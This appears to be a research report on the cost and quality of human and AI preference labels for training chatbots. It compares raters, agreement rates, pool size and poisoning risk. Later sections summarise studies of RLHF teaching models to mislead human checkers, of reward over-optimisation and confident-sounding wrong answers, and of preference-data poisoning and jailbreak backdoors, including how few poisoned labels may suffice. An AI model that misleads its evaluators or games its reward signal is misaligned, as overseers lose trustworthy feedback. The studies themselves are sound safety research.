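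Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested how well human and AI preference data substitute for each other at the same cost. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on either human preference data or pairs that a model had written and judged. They estimated that a human pair cost $1.30 and an AI pair one or two cents.

At every budget up to $1,000, AI data did at least as well as human data. But most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, and adding more then helped little or even did harm, while human data kept improving the models. On tests of helpfulness, $13,000 of the best human data beat the best AI result for two of the three models, but on summaries human data never caught up with AI data.

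In this experiment, a tenfold gain in label efficiency could cut the cost of the $13,000 result to $1,300. A developer who has $2,000 and now buys only AI feedback might then choose human raters. More AI data wouldn't have helped that developer, because the models trained on it had stopped improving. A developer satisfied with what $300 of AI data achieves would still buy AI data. A single small model wrote all of the AI pairs, and pairs from a stronger one might let the trained models improve further. A model also judged the results, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

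The human data didn't always improve the model smoothly either. One model, Qwen, had a win rate on summaries that started at 41%, fell to 20% after 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover. A developer facing a curve like that should buy several thousand labels or none. Higher label efficiency could then lead a developer that had bought none to start buying. The budget example can't show this effect because its curve is smooth.

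Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between human and AI data, and the mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. But they didn't select which cases people should judge, and that selection made a small share of human labels so useful in the Microsoft experiment.

Cheap AI judgements can also create work for people. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, proposes that companies will use far more machine evaluation as it gets cheaper, provided they have enough unmet need for it and other costs don't dominate. (Jev is a model for making quick, cheap decisions, and its developer named it after Jevons.) Hill offers no measurements to support this hypothesis, but points out that running the model is only part of the cost, because someone must also write the criteria, validate the results and deal with exceptions.

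A company can use much more evaluation while employing either more or fewer people to do it. Suppose people check 10,000 of the 100,000 answers its chatbot gives each day. The company then has a model check all 100,000 and send the doubtful ones to a person. People would check 5,000 answers a day if the model sends 5% of them, and 15,000 if it sends 15%.

### Generalists or experts

The budget example treated all labels as equally good. To choose between generalists and experts, a developer has to compare how much it learns from each for the same money.

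If a rater picks the better of two answers only half the time, their labels carry no more information than guesses. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality by the average of (2p − 1)², where p is each worker's chance of being right. The paper proves that the number of labels needed per question is inversely proportional to this average, so a crowd with half the quality score needs about twice as many labels to reach the same reliability.

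Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and a generalist 65%. An expert label is worth 0.36 on this measure and a generalist label 0.09, so one expert label is worth four generalist labels. If accuracy on harder pairs falls to 70% for the expert and 55% for the generalist, one expert label is worth sixteen generalist labels, because the generalist is now close to guessing.

In this example, the expert earns $90 an hour and the generalist $20, and both produce ten labels an hour. The table shows the cost of getting as much information as one perfectly reliable label would provide, with and without $30 an hour of overhead for recruitment, supervision and software. These figures are also illustrative.

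| Pairs | Rater | Accuracy | Cost, pay only | Cost with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Generalist | 65% | $22 | $56 |
| Ordinary | Expert | 80% | $25 | $33 |
| Hard | Generalist | 55% | $200 | $500 |
| Hard | Expert | 70% | $56 | $75 |

On ordinary pairs, with no overhead, generalists are slightly cheaper, because experts cost 4.5 times as much and their labels are worth only four times as much. The difference is too small to rely on, because the squared rule is an approximation. When raters vote on a single pair, seven generalists are needed for the majority to be right 80% of the time, not the four that the rule predicts.

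A uniform gain in label efficiency doesn't change this choice. If a new method gets ten times as much from every label, all the costs in the table fall by 90%, so the same raters are still cheaper.

Overhead does change the choice of raters, because an hour of generalist work and an hour of expert work need the same software. Overhead of just $3.33 an hour is enough to make experts the better buy on ordinary pairs. New training methods may add to this kind of cost, since generating 16 answers for every comparison costs the same whoever the rater is. But a vendor fee charged as a percentage of pay doesn't favour either group.

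The result also depends on how quickly people work. Raters on the Skywork project took from ten seconds to five minutes per pair. If experts took twice as long as generalists, ordinary pairs would cost $67 with experts and $56 with generalists, including overhead. Hard pairs would still be much cheaper with experts.

A method that sends raters mostly hard pairs therefore gives developers a strong reason to hire experts. But a pair that is hard for the model may be easy for a person. A generalist could have chosen between "positive" and "Neutral" in Google DeepMind's example. Experts probably become more useful later, once the model has learned what generalists can teach it.

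Some pairs are also hard for everyone. Karger and colleagues assume that all questions are equally difficult, but *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives each question its own chance of getting a "yes" from a perfectly reliable worker. When that chance is close to half, even perfectly reliable workers disagree. Choosing between two drug doses may need a pharmacist, but expertise won't settle a choice between two equally good wedding toasts, which may have no right answer. Before paying for experts, a developer needs to know why its model has difficulty with a pair.

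Shared error can make a large crowd worth much less than its size suggests. The calculation so far assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If the mistakes of any two raters have a correlation of r, then n raters are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

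independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, r has to be about 0.44. Even if r were only 0.1 among generalists, no number of them could be worth more than ten independent votes. On the hard pairs above, they could then never match a single expert, whose label is worth sixteen of theirs. But experts trained in the same way also share mistakes, so the second and third expert may add much less than the first.

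Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which higher pay got faster answers but not better ones, so a developer can't rely on pay for accuracy and has to find accurate people. They also proved that choosing each worker's questions based on earlier answers saves little when workers are anonymous and don't return. If the same workers came back, a developer could learn who is reliable and give them more of the work, which is a reason to keep a smaller, more stable group of raters, whether or not they have specialist credentials.

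If many developers want chemists at once, chemists' pay will rise, which weakens the case for hiring them. Marshall's conditions for a large rise in pay fit quite well, since the expert is hard to replace and accounts for a small part of the total cost. Where there are few suitable experts, higher demand may therefore raise their pay much more than it increases their number. With overhead included, an expert in the example remains a better buy than a generalist until pay reaches $170 an hour on ordinary pairs and $770 on hard pairs. Above those limits, developers would go back to generalists, and they might turn to AI feedback before pay reaches them.

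The effect on employment can be much larger than the effect on the budget. Suppose generalists produce ten labels an hour at $5 a label, including overhead. The original $1 million then paid for 20,000 hours of work. If the developer cuts its budget to $811,000, as in the example with b at 0.1, and spends all of it on experts at $12 a label, the generalists lose all their work. The new budget buys about 67,600 labels, which take the experts about 6,760 hours at the same ten labels an hour. Paid hours fall by about two thirds, while spending falls by about a fifth.

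## Experiments on rater expertise and label quality

The cost comparison above used illustrative accuracy rates of 65% for generalists and 80% for experts. The actual gap varies widely by task, and experts barely agree with each other on some questions.

### Several cheap labels or one good one

The question is older than chatbots. When services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it easy to buy quick judgements from strangers, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when several of those judgements are worth more than one good one. Suppose three raters each have a probability p of being right about a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. The majority is right with probability

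p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 92% of the time. Raters who are right 90% of the time gain less from extra votes, and a vote of three is right 97% of the time. If raters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

Raters also differ in skill. Sheng and colleagues considered three raters whose accuracies are evenly spaced. If the middle rater is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that a majority vote is more accurate than the best rater alone only when the best rater is right less than about 79% of the time. Above that, the buyer would get more accurate labels by paying only the best rater.

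They then trained classifiers on 12 standard datasets after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. Buying another label for an old example sometimes improved the classifier more than buying a label for a new one, especially when new examples cost money to prepare. Choosing which examples to relabel worked even better.

The formula assumes that a rater is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose instead that generalists are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more professional. They are still right 70% of the time on average. But a majority of eleven would get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it would be right 75% of the time instead of 92%. An expert who was right 80% of the time on both kinds would be more accurate than a majority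 vote of any number of these generalists.

### Crowds compared with experts

On some tasks a crowd does nearly as well as an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, at least three German speakers recruited online labelled each of 1,200 items. An expert then labelled 120 of them without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of those items, and on 96.3% of the ones where the crowd was unanimous.

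Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 between the expert and the crowd's majority vote, averaged 0.65 between the expert and individual crowd members, and was only 0.47 between one crowd member and another. So crowd members mostly made different mistakes, which a vote could remove.

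The crowd wasn't necessarily cheaper, though. At the rates in the earlier example, three generalist labels cost $15 with overhead, while one expert label costs $12. A developer might do better to ask two generalists first and pay an expert only when the generalists disagree.

Crowd labels looked much worse in a study of empathy. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) examined the 20 essays on which scores from crowd workers and an AI model differed most. Three assessors with doctorates chose the better score for each essay without knowing which came from the model. A majority preferred the model's score for 18 of the 20 essays, but all three did so for only eight. The assessors were all co-authors of the paper, and the essays were extreme cases. The assessors were also following a particular definition of empathy, so their instructions may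 have mattered more than their doctorates.

Google Research's advertising experiment favoured experts too, but it also changed which examples they labelled. Direct comparisons of experts and generalists are scarce in professional fields, partly because researchers assume the generalists would do worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), for example, tests AI models on data that require specialist knowledge, and leaves out crowd workers because they might not produce satisfactory labels. That assumption is reasonable for a contract or a medical record, but a developer deciding whether to pay several times as much for an expert needs to know how much worse generalists' labels would be.

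### How often experts agree

The largest of these records of experts grading a chatbot comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians judged whether each answer met a given criterion, such as referring an emergency to urgent care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Two to five physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

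The physicians agreed in the other 77.5%, but much of that agreement could have occurred by chance. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time.

Choosing different physicians wouldn't have reduced disagreement much. Consistent differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit when physicians judged cases in their own specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

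The information the physicians were given mattered more. When a conversation lacked context or its wording was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding a patient's age and medication to a prompt might therefore improve the labels more cheaply than recruiting a more specialised doctor. But it wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of it.

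Lawyers had similar trouble agreeing. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, by telling it how deep, precise and complete to be. They then recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. When a lawyer compared documents from two levels, the choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time and the intended order 66.9% of the time.

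Pooling the lawyers' choices made them far more reliable, so repeated labels can be as useful with experts as with a crowd. Each pair of levels on each task received an average of 17 judgements, and the combined rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended rankings, where 1 would be perfect.

GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work in 44 occupations, found that experts comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time.

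### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement can make raters look either worse or better than they are. Suppose two experts are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + ½(2p − 1)².

If two raters agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. Even if they agree only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, each is right about 62% of the time. This assumes that there is a right answer, but some disagreements are about values.

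Shared error has the opposite effect. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, however often that answer is wrong.

A pilot study in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) shows that agreement among experts can be misleading. Three experts judged 250 pairs of good and bad items, and agreed completely in three categories, books, brands and technology. But the preferred item came first in 95.6% of all the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6% without comparing the items. When the researchers shuffled the positions, five AI models still scored 100% in those three categories, so those pairs were too easy to be useful for distinguishing good judges from mediocre ones.

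To measure accuracy, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the raters. Running the code can provide one for programming, but legal work rarely offers such a check, since a strong brief can lose because of the facts or the judge. Yang and colleagues created a standard by building differences in quality into the documents. The better documents were usually longer, however, which weakened the standard.

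### How raters go wrong

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in each pair to reverse which one was longer, then had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing, or 11 of the 17 percentage points. The lawyers weren't necessarily fooled, because a more careful analysis may need more words. But someone with no legal training who always chose the longer document might have matched the intended order at least as often as the lawyers.

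Raters can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded, and raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but it made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The people checking the programs knew how to code, so some expertise didn't protect them, though more time might have. A developer that needs a tenth as many labels could let raters spend much longer on each one.

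Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Mechanical Turk summarise texts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A follow-up study by the same group put the figure at around 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made copying text more difficult. These estimates date from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker and less widely used. They also come from writing tasks. When a rater only chooses between two answers, there is no text to examine, so it is harder to tell whether a chatbot made the choice.

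A developer who pays a rater $5 for a label that came from a chatbot has paid about 500 times the normal price of an AI judgement. If several raters use the same chatbot, their agreement is little evidence that the label is correct. Experts have these tools too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, for clinical questions.

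Raters who use AI tools are not always cheating. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project whose guidelines for human raters covered the use of language models and web search. Looking up a drug interaction could make a generalist more accurate, but asking a chatbot which answer is better just replaces the rater's judgement with the chatbot's. A developer that allows AI assistance therefore needs to know which of these its raters are doing.

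### More time, discussion and rubrics

A developer could also try to get better labels from the raters it already has. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether discussion helps. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal, with about six minutes to do so. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

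The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. It seemed to help only when a researcher felt very confident, and those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement rose to 83% when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, but only 19 comparisons met both conditions.

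Clear labels of this kind are expensive. A developer that keeps only the fifth of its labels that raters feel sure about pays five times as much for each usable label, plus the cost of the discussion. Some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues found were simple misreadings, which more time could fix. Others were about whether a research technique would work, and the researchers had no way to find out who was right.

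In the legal experiment, a detailed rubric made even experienced lawyers less accurate, so it may not make less experienced raters more reliable. When the lawyers scored documents one at a time against a rubric that other legal experts had written, the better document got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 66.9% when they chose between two documents. In about three quarters of cases, documents of different quality got the same score on an individual criterion.

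Scoring with the rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per score compared with 1.9 minutes per comparison. Yang and colleagues value the time of lawyers recruited through a data vendor at $125 an hour, so a comparison costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10. For lawyers at large firms, whose time they value at $1,000 an hour, the costs are about $32 and $79.

These particular rubrics may be at fault, perhaps because they didn't measure the qualities the researchers varied. Rubrics also show why one document scored higher than another, which a simple choice between documents can't do.

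### AI judges compared with experts

If models can apply a rubric as well as experts can, a developer may need experts only to write it. HealthBench provides good evidence that models can do this. When GPT-4.1 applied the benchmark's criteria, it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases. The model scored 0.707 on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" judgements, almost the same as the 0.709 in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 apply 41,180 criteria to Google's AI-written medical summaries. A physician spending one minute on each criterion would have needed almost 700 hours.

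But a model doesn't have to be very accurate to agree with experts as often as they agree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an AI grader with three senior physicians on 159 items. The grader would pass if it did no worse than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the physicians' average fell within the grader's margin of error.

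*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a more general test. It compares the model with each human rater in turn to see which is closer to the judgement of the remaining raters. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after an allowance for its lower cost. The paper recommends using experts as the human raters whenever possible. The test is a sensible way to decide whether a model could replace a typical member of the group, but it can't detect a mistake that the model and the group share, and would count that mistake in the model's favour.

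Results in other professions are less encouraging. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. In the legal experiment, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the lawyers' ranking when both compared documents directly. A smaller version of the model did better, at 0.61.

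The models did worst on the research proposals. Baig and colleagues used their researchers' judgements to build a test of 92 pairs in which one researcher had a clear and confident preference. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others scored close to chance. In a separate comparison, giving Fable 5 the rubric that the human researchers had used raised its score from 46% to 60%.

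Much of the remaining gap arose because the AI judges often focused on how well the model-written proposals answered their research questions, although the rubric told them not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. That is well below chance, so taking a majority of its votes would only make the error more consistent.

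Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The 92 pairs measure only whether a model shares experienced researchers' preferences. Those preferences may be a poor guide to which research would succeed.

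### When an expert is worth the price

In the earlier cost example, the information in a label depended on the square of the rater's advantage over guessing, meaning their accuracy minus 50%. If an expert label costs k times as much as a generalist label, the expert's advantage has to be at least √k times the generalist's to provide as much information per dollar. For an expert label that costs four times as much, the advantage has to be at least twice as large.

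In that example, an expert label cost 2.4 times as much as a generalist label when overhead was included, and 4.5 times as much on pay alone. The table shows how accurate the expert would have to be to justify each price ratio.

| Generalist's accuracy | Expert's accuracy needed at 2.4 times the price | Expert's accuracy needed at 4.5 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 58% | 61% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
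| 65% | 73% | 82% |
| 70% | 81% | 92% |
| 75% | 89% | Over 100% |

The table's figures are based on the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. If generalists all accept the same confident wrong answer, an expert who recognises the error is more valuable than the table indicates.

Experts are most worth their higher price where generalists do little better than guessing. If a generalist is right about drug interactions 55% of the time, it is worth hiring a pharmacist who is right only 61% of the time, even if the pharmacist costs 4.5 times as much. Experts add much less when labeling hate speech, because ordinary people already understand the question.

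Experts are also poor value when their accuracy is close to chance. The safety researchers initially agreed 53% of the time, which implies that each was right about 62% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If an expert costs 2.4 times as much as a generalist, a generalist who is right 58% of the time would be equally good value.

The most expensive experts, the large-firm lawyers, have to meet an even higher standard because their time cost eight times as much as that of the vendor's lawyers. If the vendor's lawyers chose the better document 67% of the time, the large-firm lawyers would have to choose it 98% of the time to justify the extra cost.

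Writing criteria is a better use of very expensive experts' time. If a doctor spends an hour writing a rubric, at $120 including overhead, and a model uses it to grade 10,000 answers, the doctor's time adds about a cent to the cost of each grade. The developer still has to check that the rubric distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which the lawyers' rubrics mostly failed to do.

A developer can measure the accuracy gap before changing its workforce. Giving both groups the same 800 pairs would cost about $13,600 at the rates in the example, and would measure a ten-point difference to within about four or five points. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be larger than the difference. The correct answers have to come from a source outside the two groups. Some of the wrong answers should be long, fluent and confident, because a test without them could overstate how accurate generalists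 would be in practice.

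## What changes when a few people supply most of the feedback

Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a joke about religion is offensive, have no correct answer. When careful raters disagree about them, the trained model's answers depend on whose labels the developer buys.

Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset in which three to five raters scored each pair of answers. In 24% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had a strong preference. Carelessness may explain some of this, but more careful raters would still disagree on some pairs.

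A reward model handles real disagreement badly because it gives each answer a single score. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a religious reply, and others prefer a secular one. If 70% prefer the religious reply, the reward model scores it about 0.85 higher. The gap would be the same if every person preferred that reply 70% of the time. Training then moves the model towards the religious reply for everyone. In an experiment with controlled data, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found that this kind of averaging systematically under-serves minority groups.

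### Who the raters are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how people's preferences differ. The researchers paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rate the answers. They asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, so the dataset probably contains more disagreement than ordinary conversations do.

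The researchers then simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone, with each group picking the model it rated highest on average. As the groups shrank from 100 people to 10, they became more likely to pick a model that suited the population worse. Groups of 100 American men also chose worse for the US population than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the population on average than representative groups did, but non-white people were worse off, which a developer looking only at average satisfaction would miss.

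Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice among the four they saw. The groups in the simulation chose between finished models, so the results don't show how much a small group would change a model in training.

How much groups of raters disagree also depends on the subject. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters which action was preferable in everyday situations, and found consistent preferences across all the demographic groups it recorded. For questions like these, a smaller pool of raters may give nearly the same feedback as a larger one.

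### How the choice of raters changes a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect on training. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts related to gender. They then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about five points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. These effects are modest. Training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between women's and men's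 ratings.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, so a higher score for emotional awareness reflects GPT-4o-mini's criteria, which may differ from those of the people who supplied the ratings. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so one woman's labels are a poor substitute for labels from a sample of women.

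A diverse pool of raters also needs diverse answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. The models' answers in English matched the values of only 41% of people. Four answers sampled from one model usually included none that expressed traditional values, so raters who would have preferred such an answer could not show it.

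Methods that choose the most informative comparison are limited by the answers available to them. If all 16 answers available to Google DeepMind's algorithm reflect the same values, no comparison between them will reveal a disagreement about values.

### Whether experts want what the public wants

A developer that moves its budget from generalists to experts may also change the values its model learns. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects safety ratings for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, 173 raters in the US and India rated 990 conversations, each of which received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 American raters of different ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 after quality checks.

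Trust-and-safety experts also judged those 350 conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. They called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd called safe, and did the reverse for only 4%. The experts worked in-house and helped to write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied company policy more exactly than the crowd. They may also have recognised dangers the crowd missed. Either way, a model trained only on their labels would probably refuse more than most of the crowd thought necessary.

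Experts and crowd workers also disagree about whether a reply is sympathetic. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. The study attributes such disagreements to crowd workers missing nuance or context, which would make them errors of skill rather than differences in values.

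Experts also disagree about questions of value, so hiring them doesn't settle those questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether a chatbot's answers were therapeutically appropriate, and it traces their disagreement to different clinical philosophies. A developer that hires two psychiatrists may therefore be choosing a clinical philosophy without knowing it.

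OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's views with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts where the best behaviour is debatable. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

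OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and postponed or rejected others. It was cautious partly because people had judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. The 80% figure may overstate support for the written rules, because the model that applied them had also learned from human preferences.

### The weight of each label and each rater

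If 20,000 labels can replace 200,000, each label has about ten times as much influence. Whether each rater also has more influence depends on how the developer reduces the number of labels.

Labels from one person reflect that person's tastes, so a thousand of them reveal less about the population than one label from each of a thousand people. The formula for correlated raters in the economics section applies here. The table uses an illustrative correlation of 0.05 between any two labels from the same person on questions of value. It shows how many labels from separate people would estimate the population's average preference equally well.

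| Labels | Raters | Labels per rater | Share of labels from one rater | Equivalent labels from separate people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 3,900 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 5% | 390 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.5% | 3,400 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 13,800 |

The developer loses little information about what people want if it keeps all 200 raters and gives each a tenth of the work, but it loses 90% of it if it keeps 20 raters and dismisses the rest. With 2,000 raters, it would know far more than before the cut, but it would have to recruit and instruct 2,000 people for about an hour's work each.

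AI projects have relied heavily on a few people before. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which roughly 20 crowd workers supplied about 80% of the data. With more efficient training, a group that small could supply enough feedback to train a much better model.

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry than random ones, since the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured already allows for some random mistakes. They simulated only one rater, so they couldn't show what happens when several people share a mistake. Suppose a fifth of qualified raters wrongly believe that ice is good for burns. A developer that hires three of them at random has a 10% chance of getting a majority who believe it. With 25 raters, the chance is below one in a thousand.

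A mistaken guideline affects a large pool of raters as much as a small one, since everyone follows the same instructions. The mistake costs less to correct when there are fewer labels to replace, but a smaller pool also has fewer people who might question the guideline. In online training, the early labels also influence which comparisons the algorithm requests later, so correcting only the bad labels may not be enough. Lambert points out that outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as its raters' guidelines intended, because developers keep that work private.

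OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far one faulty training signal can spread. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit also appeared in responses without it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples helped the habit spread. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

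Goblins are easy to notice and mostly harmless. OpenAI doesn't say whether human labels contributed to the faulty reward, but a mistaken preference in a small set of labels could spread the same way.

### Deliberate tampering

Someone could also supply false labels on purpose. Researchers disagree about how many it would take to change a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which corrupting 0.3% to 0.5% of the preference data was enough. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found RLHF "surprisingly robust", but warned that results might differ when the labels are collected online. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical result that misleading a model may require a large set of false preferences.

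The number of false labels may matter more than their share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a similar number of corrupted examples affected models of very different sizes, even when the larger models trained on 20 times as much clean data. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The study didn't use preference labels, but if the same is true of them, collecting fewer labels makes tampering no easier. If the share matters more, tampering does get easier, because corrupting 0.5% of the labels takes 1,000 false ones in a set of 200,000 but only 100 in a set of 20,000, which one rater could produce in ten hours.

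A small pool has some advantage because a developer can vet 20 raters more thoroughly than 2,000. The developer can also use a training method that tolerates false labels. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) proposes one that treats a small part of the data as possible outliers. But sincere minority opinions can also look like outliers, so the developer should check whose labels the method discounts.

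### Learning to please an imperfect score

A reward model only estimates what raters prefer, so training also rewards answers that the model scores too highly. Suppose the answers raters preferred on treating burns were usually written in a confident tone. The reward model may learn to score confident answers higher, and the language model may then learn to sound increasingly certain whether or not its advice is right. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

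To study over-optimisation, researchers usually train a small reward model on a simulated rater's labels, so they can compare the reward model's score, which training maximises, with the simulated rater's "true" score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this method and found that more labels led to better answers and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned very little. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't.

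Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the damage depends on the number of labels. In their simplified model, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much the quality of answers varies, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training brings no improvement and risks over-optimisation.

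Because a logarithm grows slowly, a tenfold cut in labels does limited harm. Going from 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 lowers the ceiling by about 9% if p is 1, and by 21% if p is one in a thousand. The developer would also have to stop training sooner. A curve of this shape closely fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 300,000 simulated comparisons. But their proof assumes that the developer chooses comparisons without any information about the quality of the answers. Google DeepMind's algorithm uses earlier labels to choose later comparisons, so this ceiling may not apply to it.

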